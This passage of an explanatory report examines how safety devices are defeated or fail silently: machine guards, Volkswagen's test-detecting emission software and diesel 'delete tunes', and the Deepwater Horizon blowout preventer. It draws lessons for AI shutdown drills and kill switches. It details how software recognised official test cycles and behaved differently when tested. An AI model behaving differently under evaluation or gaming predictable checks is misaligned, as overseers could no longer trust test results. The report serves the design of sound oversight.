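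The loss F in the condition G > p × F is much larger here than it was for American drivers with seat-belt interlocks. But the heaviest penalties follow serious accidents, and a defeated guard may cause none for years. The chance of detection is also low when workers can reconnect a device before an inspector reaches the machine. More than half of the operators in the 2006 study were unclear about the consequences of defeating a device, both at work and in law, which weakens the deterrent further.

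### The EU Machinery Regulation

From January 2027, Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive and applies in every member state without national implementing laws. It keeps the Directive's basic rules on guards. According to the text quoted by the consultancy IBF Solutions, guards must "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational" and must obstruct the view of the work as little as possible. They must also allow essential tool changes and maintenance, if possible without anyone removing the guard or disabling the device. The Directive's predecessor, in force during the 2006 study, also prohibited guards that were easy to bypass, yet at least half of the machines with defeated safeguards in that study had a CE mark.

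The larger changes concern software. Control systems will have to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. Machines will also have to log interventions in safety-related software. An inspector can often see a defeated switch but has to analyze software closely to find alterations, so the log could make some bypasses easier to detect, but only if someone reads it. Makers will need an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behavior.

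The Regulation also gives anyone who substantially modifies a machine the duties of its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if the original maker did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that further protective measures are needed. This rule could discourage a company from adding a missing set-up mode to an old machine, although DGUV advised under the Directive that a retrofit that lowers the risk does not usually count as a substantial modification.

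Most of the Regulation's new duties fall on companies that make, import or sell machines. Employers who only use the machines still fall under separate workplace-safety laws, so the Regulation does little about managers who know that a guard has been bypassed and let work continue.

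## Emission controls defeated by manufacturers and by owners

Cars and trucks sold in the United States must limit the pollution in their exhaust, but both manufacturers and owners have defeated the equipment that does this. Manufacturers wrote software that cleaned the exhaust during official tests and let it get much dirtier on the road. Owners of diesel pickups bought software and parts that let them remove the controls altogether. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls such software and parts defeat devices, a term its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* defines as anything that bypasses, defeats or disables a required element of a vehicle's emission controls.

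Most of the cases concern nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form ozone and fine particles and so contribute to asthma attacks and early deaths. Diesel engines emit a lot of NOx. *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (Canis, Lattanzio et al., 2016), a report for Congress, explains that engine settings that produce less NOx tend to produce more soot. Equipment that removes NOx from the exhaust either burns extra fuel or needs a tank of urea solution and a pump. Anyone who turns these controls down can therefore gain fuel economy, power or space, or save on maintenance.

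### The certification test

Before selling a car model in the United States, a manufacturer must test it to get a certificate from EPA. A technician drives the car through a fixed pattern of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and instruments analyze the exhaust. The main pattern, the FTP-75 cycle, represents city driving. Two others represent fast, aggressive driving and driving in hot weather with the air conditioning on. The diesel cars in the later Volkswagen scandal had to emit no more than 0.07 grams of NOx per mile for ten years or 120,000 miles.

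A fixed test cycle lets regulators compare cars fairly and repeat a disputed test. But the cycles are public, so a manufacturer knows in advance how fast the car will be going at every second. A car on rollers also behaves in ways that a car on a road does not, such as covering miles without anyone turning the steering wheel.

Manufacturers run most of the tests themselves, including those on cars already in use. EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, also runs tests, but on only a few dozen vehicles a year, according to Canis and colleagues. The tests on cars in use also took place on a dynamometer, so they could miss anything that happened only on the road.

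### Truck engines in the 1990s

EPA has caught manufacturers using defeat devices since the 1970s, and Volkswagen was among the first, in 1973. The largest case before 2015 involved heavy truck engines. By the 1990s, computers controlled these engines, and during highway driving the computers switched them to a mode that saved fuel but emitted more NOx, according to DieselNet, a technical news site. The certification test did not reveal this because it imitated stop-and-go city driving. According to Truckinginfo's *Judge Approves Emissions Settlement*, the government put the engines' highway pollution at up to three times the expected amount.

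In October 1998, seven manufacturers, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle the charges. The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) called the settlement the largest enforcement action in the history of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Only $83.4 million of the total was a civil penalty, or roughly $65 for each of the approximately 1.3 million engines covered. The companies denied breaking the law and, according to Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, complained that the agency had known what they were doing.

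These engines only had to respond to steady highway speeds, which the test did not include, so they did not need to recognize the test. Adding highway driving to the test cycle would have exposed them, but not software that could recognize the cycle.

### How Volkswagen's software worked

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market, where NOx limits were about to become stricter. According to court filings summarized in the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers concluded that they could not build a diesel that both met the new limit and attracted enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the emissions test.

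Volkswagen's software compared the car's driving with the published test cycles. When it found a match, it ran the emission controls fully and the car met the limit. Otherwise it cut the controls back sharply, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Some engineers objected, but a senior manager let the project go ahead. The company put the software in its American diesels from model year 2009 and advertised them as "clean diesel".

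Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some Volkswagen cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode. In 2014 Volkswagen changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only after detecting a test. It also added a check on the angle of the steering wheel to detect dynamometer tests more reliably. Volkswagen installed these changes in cars already on the road through a software update, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

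Drivers gained from the cheating without knowing it. Canis and colleagues cite a Consumer Reports comparison in which fuel economy dropped noticeably when the emission controls were fully working. Customers therefore had no reason to complain, unlike the drivers the seat-belt interlock annoyed every day.

### The road tests that exposed it

The evidence against Volkswagen began with a small study by outsiders. European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times the NOx that European standards allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted similar measurements of diesels sold in the United States and hired a team at West Virginia University. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that the team received about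 $69,000.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three nearly new cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW. The researchers checked that none had stored any fault codes. A portable instrument in the car measured the exhaust on five routes, which covered a highway near Los Angeles, the centers of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. The Volkswagens also went through the standard test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-pollution regulator.

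| Car | NOx control | FTP-75 laboratory test | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen A | Trap that stores NOx | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen B | Urea injection | Under half the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Urea injection | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Faulty instruments could not easily explain the gap, because the team had compared the portable equipment with laboratory equipment. Cold engines, which emit more NOx, could not easily explain it either. The laboratory test included a cold start, while the road tests began with warm engines, which should have made emissions lower on the road.

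The team also drove Volkswagen B nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit on that trip, but stayed within the limit on flat highway with the cruise control on. This made deliberate cheating harder to recognize, since a car without a defeat device might also do well at a steady speed and badly on hills. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of using a defeat device, and they warned that three cars could not support conclusions about diesels in general. But the BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving.

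### From the first questions to the admission

CARB and EPA began investigating the discrepancy in 2014, testing cars themselves and asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, the company's employees used data and presentations to blame innocent technical faults. Volkswagen at first said that a software problem caused the emissions and that a voluntary recall could fix it.

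On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen admitted to EPA and CARB that its 2.0-liter diesels contained a defeat device, according to a letter from CARB (2015). EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18, and the scandal became public. EPA also said it would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, so the company could not sell them.

The first notice covered nearly half a million cars with 2.0-liter engines. A second, in November, covered 3.0-liter engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen later acknowledged that every 3.0-liter diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device. In all, it sold about 590,000 affected vehicles in the country and reportedly 11 million worldwide.

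In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. It had already agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion for cars with the smaller engines and $1 billion for those with the larger ones, including the cost of dealing with the cars and offsetting their pollution. The total was $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each affected car in the United States, which is more than the 2015 list price of a new diesel Jetta ($26,665).

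The prospect of losses on this scale did not prevent a scheme that lasted nearly ten years. Under the deterrence condition G > p × F, the company had reason to expect a low p, because official tests used the cycles that its software recognized. Past settlements also suggested a far smaller F. Canis and colleagues note that the government once sought $58 billion from Toyota over environmental violations and settled for terms that included a $34 million penalty. The Clean Air Act also requires courts to consider whether a civil penalty would put the violator out of business.

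Repairing the cars took much longer than issuing the notices. Some cars needed new hardware as well as new software, and EPA and CARB were still approving modifications in July 2018. They rejected Volkswagen's proposed modification for Passats with manual transmissions.

### Why the passed tests proved little

An official emissions test is evidence about ordinary driving only if the car works the same way in both situations. Volkswagen's diesels passed these tests for years, which would normally be strong evidence that they complied, but their software made them run differently during a test. Cars without the software passed too, so repeating the standard test could not have distinguished the two.

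Suppose a regulator believes that 5 percent of diesel models contain software that recognizes the emissions test. If models with and without the software always pass the standard test cycle, the regulator should still put the chance that a model has it at 5 percent, however many times the model passes. Now suppose that 90 percent of models without the software pass an unfamiliar road test, but only 10 percent of models with it do. A single pass on the road test lowers the chance that a model has the software to about 0.6 percent. A failure raises it to about 32 percent, which justifies an investigation, though the model still probably doesn't have the software.

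Cars can also fail road tests without having a defeat device. ICCT found other diesels that exceeded American or European NOx limits on the road, but when Canis and colleagues wrote, the authorities had accused only Volkswagen of using defeat devices in the affair. Regulators therefore need to be able to question a manufacturer about a failure and examine its software. Road measurements revealed the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions, but it took another year and a half to get the company to explain it.

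A predictable test measures only how a system behaves while being tested. An annual shutdown drill for a hosted AI model would have this weakness if the provider knew the date and procedure in advance. The provider could bring in its best engineers, move difficult workloads elsewhere and rehearse the steps. The drill would then show that the provider can stop the model after a week of preparation, but not whether it can do so without preparation, as an emergency would require.

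### On-road and less predictable tests

On September 25, 2015, a week after the first notice, EPA told all manufacturers that it would add extra evaluations to its own checks to find defeat devices. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reproduces the agency's letter. In California, CARB similarly announced enhanced testing for modern diesel cars. The regulators would no longer limit themselves to the published test cycles. A manufacturer can write software to recognize a cycle it knows, but recognizing a test it has never seen is much harder.

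The new approach produced results quickly. CARB ran its screening tests on a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Volkswagen Touareg, and by November 2 EPA had issued its notice about the 3.0-liter engines, which had been in cars on sale for years.

Volkswagen's 2017 settlement also required it to test its vehicles on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating. Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already adding road tests to the approval process for new models (ICCT, 2014). European emission standards had also been weaker than American ones because they applied only when a car was new.

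Road tests are harder to interpret than laboratory tests because traffic, hills and weather vary. Regulators can keep the standard laboratory cycle to compare models and add road tests to help check whether the laboratory results describe ordinary driving.

Disclosure rules can help regulators deal with functions that testing misses. American manufacturers must tell EPA about every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part or software function that changes how the emission controls work under particular conditions. Some are legitimate, such as those that protect an engine from damage. Volkswagen did not disclose its software, and the government's complaint treated this as a separate violation. Regulators who find an undisclosed function can establish a disclosure violation without proving what the function was for, although a dishonest company may still try to hide it.

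### Owners who remove the controls

Owners often disable emission controls to avoid the cost of maintaining filters and catalysts, or to get more power or better mileage. Unlike manufacturers, they do not have to cheat on a laboratory test. The practice is especially popular with owners of diesel pickups. They usually use a device called a tuner to install a "delete tune", a software file that reprograms the engine's computer. The tune keeps the "check engine" light off even after someone has removed the filter and catalyst, often replacing them with plain pipe.

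The Clean Air Act prohibits anyone from knowingly removing or disabling an emission control on a vehicle after its sale. This rule applies to owners as well as mechanics, whereas federal law left drivers free to disconnect their seat-belt interlocks. The Act also prohibits anyone from making, selling, offering or installing a part if one of its main effects is to defeat an emission control and the person knows, or should know, that buyers will use it that way.

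EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates how many trucks no longer had working emission controls. EPA investigators collected sales records from companies that sold delete tunes between 2009 and 2019. They counted each tune or tuner sold as one truck, because manufacturers usually lock the software to a single vehicle. This gave a confirmed total of 352,109 trucks.

Some records came from distributors that sold only part of a manufacturer's output. EPA assumed that each such distributor accounted for 25, 50 or 75 percent of sales, depending on how many other sellers it could find. If a distributor had sold 3,000 tunes and EPA assumed a 75 percent share, the estimate became 4,000. These additions raised the total to 557,478 trucks, about 15 percent of the comparable diesel pickups built since 2003. That is close to the number of cars with defeat devices that Volkswagen sold in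 the United States.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The percentages were rough guesses, and some buyers may never have used their tunes. But EPA left out 12 product lines for which it had no sales data, trucks that kept some of their controls, and all other kinds of vehicle. The agency stressed that it was describing what its investigations had found and could not estimate the national rate.

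EPA estimated the extra pollution by multiplying the number of trucks by the miles each would still travel and by the increase in emissions per mile. A modern diesel pickup emits about 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, while trucks without controls emitted roughly eight to ten grams in tests. If a truck's emissions rise from 0.2 to 9 grams per mile, it emits an extra 880 kilograms, or nearly one US ton, over another 100,000 miles. EPA's total was about 570,000 tons of extra NOx, also close to a ton per truck.

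This total covers the trucks' remaining lives, so much of the pollution was still to come when EPA published the figure. Some later accounts, including one by CBS News, describe the full amount as already emitted. EPA compared the effect to adding more than nine million properly working diesel pickups to the roads. A truck without controls also pollutes far more per mile than Volkswagen's cars did, since even 40 times the limit of 0.07 grams is only 2.8 grams.

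Half of these trucks were no more than three years old when their emission controls were disabled, so worn-out parts were not the only reason. The practice was most common in rural and northern states, including North Dakota, where EPA estimated that it affected about a quarter of comparable diesel pickups built since 2003.

### Why enforcement targeted the sellers

EPA found invoices for these products in all 50 states and about 83 percent of counties. It had far too few staff to inspect hundreds of thousands of privately owned trucks, and a delete tune hides the most obvious sign of tampering. But only 28 companies had made the tunes behind EPA's estimate. Nearly every owner who removed the hardware also needed a tune to keep the engine's computer from detecting the missing parts, so EPA could prevent thousands of owners from tampering by stopping one manufacturer.

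The agency therefore concentrated on the companies that made and sold the products, on commercial fleets, and on repair shops that removed controls routinely. It made the issue a national enforcement priority for 2020 to 2023. By November 2020, it had resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices. It left most enforcement against individual owners to the states, many of which have their own laws against driving or selling a tampered vehicle.

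In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for each defeat device, but companies could settle for much less. Canis and colleagues list two cases from 2013, when the maximum was $3,750. Casper's Electronics paid $80,000 over 44,000 devices that imitated a working oxygen sensor, which is less than $2 each. Edge Products paid $500,000 over 9,000 devices, or about $56 each. Both also had to recall or buy back products, which may have cost them more than the penalties, but fines this low would do little to deter a profitable seller.

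EPA also had trouble finding all the sellers. Many operated online, resold each other's products and kept poor records. EPA could also intervene through large online marketplaces, since one marketplace could remove the listings of many small sellers at once.

### United States v. eBay

In 2023 the government sued eBay in a federal court in Brooklyn, accusing it of unlawfully selling products including aftermarket defeat devices and restricted pesticides. The government alleged that 343,011 defeat devices were involved, about a third as many as EPA had dealt with in its 70-odd earlier cases.

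The judge dismissed the case in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *EBay Beats Clean Air Suit Over Selling Polluting Car Parts* (2024) reports that the decision relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The government had pointed to the help eBay gives its sellers. But International Business Times' *Ebay Off The Hook For Allegedly Selling Banned Car Parts, Restricted Pesticides* reports that the judge held that automatic emails and payment software were neutral tools and did not contribute to what made the products illegal.

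The government appealed the dismissal but dropped the appeal on April 24, 2025, according to *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025), a note by the law firm Sidley. The dismissal stands, although no higher court has reviewed it and it does not bind judges in other cases. Individual eBay sellers can still be liable, but the government would have to pursue them one at a time.

Section 230 does not protect every company that helps people exchange delete tunes. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the same region revived a government lawsuit against EZ Lynk, which makes a device for reprogramming vehicles. The Second Circuit (2025) found that, if the government's allegations are true, EZ Lynk "directly and materially contributed" to creating the tunes and so cannot claim immunity. A company may therefore lose its protection if it helps develop an illegal product, while a marketplace that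 only hosts the listings keeps it. This distinction could also matter for platforms that host AI model weights.

### The end of criminal prosecutions for tampering

The part of the Clean Air Act that sets vehicle standards does not provide for criminal penalties. Prosecutors therefore relied on another provision, which makes it a crime to tamper with a monitoring device that the Act requires someone to maintain. They argued that this provision covers a vehicle's onboard diagnostics, the system that detects faults in the emission controls and turns on the warning light. Since delete tunes override this system, prosecutors could use the argument to bring criminal charges against people who sold or installed the tunes.

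In July 2025 a body-shop owner appealing a conviction challenged this reading. The owner's lawyers argued that the Act does not require anyone to maintain onboard diagnostics after a vehicle is sold, so tampering with them can lead only to civil penalties. In November, President Trump pardoned a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emission controls on diesel trucks.

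The Justice Department adopted the defense lawyers' position in January 2026. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche ordered prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop pending ones. The order could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations. The EPA's head of enforcement also told staff to stop pursuing such cases criminally.

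The appeals court had not yet ruled on the argument, and EPA's career lawyers disagreed with it. In an internal memo, they wrote that Congress had wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use, not only when new, and that the law required the diagnostics to keep working. The Justice Department publicly gave broader reasons, including using its resources efficiently and avoiding too many criminal penalties in environmental law.

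E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* called the decision an about-face because the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had both made these cases a major area of enforcement. Congress had not changed the ban on tampering. Control over vehicles after sale had come to depend on action against a small number of sellers, and it weakened once the government no longer wanted to use its strongest penalties against them.

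Tampering remains illegal, and National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) warns companies that civil penalties can still be costly. But a seller can treat a civil penalty, unlike a prison sentence, as a business expense. The new policy has also helped at least one company already punished for tampering. In March 2026 a federal court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts, a large seller of aftermarket parts, and canceled the rest of its criminal fines. Sidley (2026), whose lawyers represented the company, notes that the government did not oppose the request.

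## Blowout preventers on offshore oil wells

A safety device can stop working even when no one wants to disable it. In April 2010, the blowout preventer beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, failed to seal the Macondo oil well. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that 11 workers were killed and an estimated 130 million gallons of oil spilled over 87 days. Investigators later found wiring faults and dead batteries in the preventer's emergency controls. The crew's routine tests could not have revealed these problems.

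### How a blowout preventer works

While a crew drills, the weight of a dense fluid called drilling mud holds back the oil and gas in the rock. If the mud is too light or a cement seal fails, oil and gas enter the well. Drillers call this a kick, and it can become a blowout if nobody stops it. On a deepwater well, the blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on the seabed at the top of the well. The drillpipe runs through the middle of the stack, and a wide tube called the riser connects the stack to the rig.

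The most detailed account of the Deepwater Horizon's preventer is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). The preventer had four kinds of closing device:

| Device | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Annular preventer | Squeezes rubber around whatever is in the well, or closes an empty hole | Holds less pressure than a pipe ram |
| Pipe ram | Closes around the drillpipe | Cannot seal a hole with no pipe in it |
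| Blind shear ram | Cuts the drillpipe and seals the well | Usually cannot cut the thick joints between lengths of pipe |
| Casing shear ram | Cuts thicker pipe | Does not seal the well |

A crew facing a kick normally closes an annular preventer first. The blind shear ram is for emergencies. Its two blades close from opposite sides, cut the pipe and then seal the hole.

To close any of these devices, someone on the rig presses a button, which sends a signal down a cable to two control pods on the preventer, one blue and one yellow. A computer in the pod switches on current to a coil of wire. The coil's magnetic field lifts a plunger inside a valve, which lets pressurized fluid through to push the ram shut.

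An explosion could cut the cables, so the preventer also had a "deadman" function that closed the blind shear ram automatically. Once the crew armed it, the function activated if the pods lost contact with each other and also lost power, communication, and hydraulic pressure from the rig. The pods then ran on their own batteries and used pressurized fluid stored on the seabed. Each pod held two computers, and any one of the four was supposed to be able to complete the sequence.

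### What the regulator knew before 2010

Years earlier, the Minerals Management Service, then the federal offshore regulator, had hired WEST Engineering Services to examine whether these rams could cut the pipe that rigs were using. WEST's *Mini Shear Study* (2002) reviewed 14 recently upgraded rigs that the firm had worked with. Only seven had tried cutting pipe, and five of them cut it and sealed the well in tests at the surface. WEST then added the extra pressure that the ram would have to overcome in deep water. One of the five failed on this calculation and another lacked the necessary data, which left three passes out of six.

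Even that result was optimistic, because it left out the pressure of a kick, which is when a crew would need the ram. WEST estimated that a modest kick and heavy mud together could raise the pressure the ram needed by 20 percent or more. The industry's standard test was easier still, using pipe that weighed 19.5 pounds per foot and no pressure in the well, while some deepwater rigs were using pipe of more than 40 pounds per foot.

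WEST Engineering Services had not chosen its small sample at random, so the results cannot give a failure rate for all rigs. But WEST called the picture "grim" and knew of no rule requiring a preventer to be able to cut the pipe in use. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, commissioned a larger study, *Evaluation of Sheer Ram Capabilities*, which WEST completed in September 2004. The study's stated main question was whether a rig's equipment could cut the planned pipe under the most demanding conditions, and at what pressure.

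In 2003 WEST also examined backup controls for the same regulator. It recommended a deadman for rigs like the Deepwater Horizon, but warned that crews had no way to check whether one worked. If a sensor or battery failed, they would find out only when the deadman did not fire in an emergency. Federal rules did not require a deadman on such rigs until after the disaster.

### The night of the blowout

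On April 20, 2010, Transocean's crew was preparing to leave the well, which BP owned, for another installation to produce oil from later. Staff of both companies misread a pressure test and believed that cement had sealed the bottom of the well. Oil and gas began flowing in at about 8:51 p.m. At about 9:43 the crew closed an annular preventer, but it leaked. Four minutes later they closed at least one pipe ram, which sealed the well. But gas had already entered the riser, and at about 9:49 the first explosions shook the rig. A crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button, which should have closed the blind shear ram and released the rig, but there was no sign that it worked.

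The explosions probably met the conditions for the deadman to fire. But wires in the blue pod were missing, broken or wrongly connected. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board believes these faults made the pod behave as if it had lost contact with the rig, so it drained a critical battery before the accident.

The yellow pod had a different fault. The valve that closed the blind shear ram had two coils, each strong enough to open it alone, but someone had wired them so that their magnetic fields canceled out when both received current. The valve should therefore have stayed shut, but another battery had probably failed, so only one coil received current and the valve opened.

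The ram closed on a pipe that had buckled and lay partly outside the blades. It cut some of the pipe and squeezed the rest, so the well was not sealed and oil flowed again through the punctured pipe. According to the board, the pipe probably buckled because the crew had closed a pipe ram minutes earlier, which trapped high pressure inside the pipe while the pressure outside fell. No pipe is perfectly straight, and a large enough pressure difference bends a slightly curved pipe further until it buckles.

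On this account, the faulty wiring did not cause the spill, because a correctly wired preventer would also have closed on an off-center pipe that it could not cut. But the faulty wiring could easily have disabled the deadman in another blowout, when the pipe was straight.

### Where the investigations disagree

Investigators disagree about when the blind shear ram first closed. On April 22, underwater robots triggered another automatic function that closes the same ram, and video supports this. Drilling Contractor, a trade magazine, notes that earlier investigations assumed the pipe had buckled days into the blowout, whereas the board placed it in the first minutes. BP, the regulator and two national inquiries considered whether the deadman fired on April 20, but published before the tests on the recovered preventer were complete.

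Transocean later argued that the blue pod had fired successfully and that its battery ran down afterward. The board rejected this and also reinterpreted earlier tests of the yellow pod's valve, which had seemed to show that the valve opened with current in both coils. Later work showed that the test equipment had powered both coils when the testers meant to power one, and one when they meant to power both. With this corrected, the valve always opened with one coil powered and, with one exception, stayed shut with both powered.

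The cause of the buckling is also in dispute. Earlier reports blamed either the rush of oil up the well or forces pushing on the ends of the pipe. The board calculated that the flow alone could not have bent the pipe. It thought the weight of the equipment above was unlikely to have bent it, but could not rule this out because BP and Cameron, the preventer's manufacturer, did not supply the data it needed.

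The board had more complete test results than most of its predecessors, but its account still depends on inference. It had to model the pressures in the well, and it inferred from a failure in later tests on land that the yellow pod's battery was dead on April 20. That inference is plausible because batteries deliver less power in cold water.

### Why routine tests missed the faults

The crew tested the preventer's ordinary functions every week. The blind shear ram had a low-pressure closing circuit for an empty hole and a high-pressure one for cutting pipe, each with its own valve. Testing only the low-pressure circuit satisfied the rules, but the miswired valve was on the high-pressure circuit. Neither federal rules nor industry guidance required anyone to test the deadman.

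Cameron's and Transocean's procedures for checking rebuilt valves would have exposed the crossed wires, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had followed them. In the weeks before the accident, Transocean had paid an outside firm to assess the rig. The firm's recommendations included painting, treating corrosion, replacing missing valve handles and recertifying the annular preventers.

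A test of the whole deadman could have missed the faults too. The sequence succeeds if either pod works, so a crew watching the ram close would not know if the other pod had failed. Backup systems make a device more reliable, but they also hide faults unless someone tests each one alone. Cameron's factory test checked each of the four computers separately. After the disaster, regulators required a deadman test on the rig and another on the seabed, but in 2014 the board warned that a preventer with the same faults could still pass both.

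The preventer's tests left out the parts that mattered in an emergency. Unlike Volkswagen's software, the preventer had no means of detecting a test. A provider with two independent ways of stopping an AI model could make the same mistake by using both at once in a drill, because a successful drill would show only that at least one of them worked, not which.

Cutting pipe can damage the blind shear ram, so crews normally test the ram on an empty hole and rely on the manufacturer's figures for its cutting strength. The Deepwater Horizon's crew exceeded those figures for most of the drilling by using 6⅝-inch pipe, which the ram could not reliably cut. At least one senior supervisor knew this. As a workaround, Transocean planned to cut the pipe with the casing shear ram and then close the blind shear ram, but the deadman could not carry out both steps. By April 20 the crew had changed to 5½-inch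 pipe.

### The arithmetic of latent failure

Engineers use a simple formula to estimate how much latent failures matter. Suppose a device develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year, and a proof test every T years finds and repairs them. The chance that a fault appears between two tests is about λT. On average it appears halfway through the interval and stays hidden for the other half. The average probability that the device fails when someone needs it is therefore about

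λT / 2.

This approximation works only when λT is small. Over long intervals it overstates the risk, because a device that has already failed cannot fail again. If faults occur at a constant rate, the exact average is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

For a device with λ = 0.1, or one fault per ten years of working life on average, the two formulas give these results:

| Time between tests | λT / 2 | Exact average |
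|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| One year | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ten years | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The same device thus fails in about one in 240 emergencies if it is tested monthly, and in more than one in three over a decade without tests. By the end of that decade, there is a 63 percent chance that it has already failed.

Norwegian guidance described by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board requires a preventer to fail less than once in 100 attempts to seal around pipe or close an empty hole. At a failure rate of λ = 0.1 per year, a preventer would need testing at least every ten weeks to meet that target. The guidance sets no target for cutting pipe. It also covers only failures after someone presses the button, so it leaves out the risk that the crew notices the kick too late.

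The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. If a monthly test can detect only half of them, and the rest stay hidden for ten years, the average probability of failure is about 0.21, some fifty times higher than with a complete monthly test. Running the incomplete test every week would barely change this. The reliability of a rarely used emergency device therefore depends on how recently it passed a realistic test.

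### The well control rules

Since the disaster, the main argument over testing has been about how often crews must close preventers and check that they hold pressure. The Minerals Management Service (1997) had already extended the maximum interval between tests from 7 days to 14, after a study found no statistical difference in failure rates between the two intervals. The industry later wanted 21 days. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, cites an estimate that each test interrupts drilling for about eight hours. A 21-day interval would mean about nine fewer tests a year, saving three days of drilling, or $1.5 million for a rig that costs $500,000 a day.

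After the disaster, the Interior Department split the old regulator and gave responsibility for safety to a new agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016) gathered the requirements for preventers into one place, added real-time monitoring of wells and adopted many of the investigators' recommendations. Companies soon sought exceptions, and Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, a timeline of the rules, cites reporting that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers by May 2019.

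In comments on a proposed revision, the American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups asked for the 21-day interval in the institute's own standard, arguing that experience had proved it adequate (API (2018)).

 The 2019 rule kept 14 days as the default but let companies apply for permission to test every 21 days.

The government argued against frequent testing on the grounds that it wears out the equipment. The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* described one change as a way to check that a critical component was ready without unnecessary wear. SPE's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout-Preventer and Well-Control Regulations* reports that the 2019 rule left 274 of the 342 provisions unchanged, and that BSEE said none of its revisions contradicted the recommendations made after the spill. Environmental groups sued in June 2019,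 alleging that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule. Four years later, under a new administration, BSEE said that the 2019 rule had weakened certain safety provisions.

The 21-day interval matters less than the dispute suggests. For a device that fails at a rate of 0.1 per year, lengthening the test interval from 14 to 21 days raises the average probability of failure when needed from about 0.002 to 0.003. A pressure test shows that the seals hold, but not that the deadman system will fire or that the ram can cut the pipe, so more frequent pressure tests would not have exposed the Deepwater Horizon's wiring faults.

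BSEE kept the 21-day option in its 2023 rule but tightened other requirements. According to Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October*, companies had to report failure data to BSEE as well as to a designated third party, and start investigating a failure within 90 days. If BSEE could not witness a test, companies had to send it the results within 72 hours. The American Petroleum Institute, quoted in an Associated Press report republished by Insurance Journal, called the rule another political swing that would not meaningfully improve safety. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that had sued, said it ended "industry self-policing" but did not go far enough.

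U.S. rules on outside verification have changed repeatedly. The 2016 rule provided for verification organizations that BSEE approved, and the 2019 rule revised this. The 2023 rule made companies submit their independent verifiers' qualifications with their permit applications. Britain, Norway and Australia also require independent verification of critical safety equipment offshore. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board supports the practice but warns that, without an active regulator, it can become a formality in which one company pays another to declare it safe.

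In February 2026, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) proposed loosening the 2023 requirements. Companies would keep their verifiers' qualifications on file and supply them only on request. They would have 120 days to start investigating a failure, and would no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if BSEE had designated a third party to collect them. BSEE expected no harm to safety and said the extra time could keep companies from raising a preventer to the surface too early. It estimated the savings at about $43,000 a year for the whole industry, roughly the cost of two hours of drilling on the most expensive rigs.

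Regulators amended the section on testing in August 2026, but eCFR's *What are the BOP system testing requirements?* shows that it still sets a 14-day limit between pressure tests. A month earlier, the Interior Department had merged BSEE with the agency that leases offshore areas to oil companies, reversing the split made after the disaster. Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reports that people who had investigated offshore regulation after the spill warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight.

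## Kill switches in automated share trading

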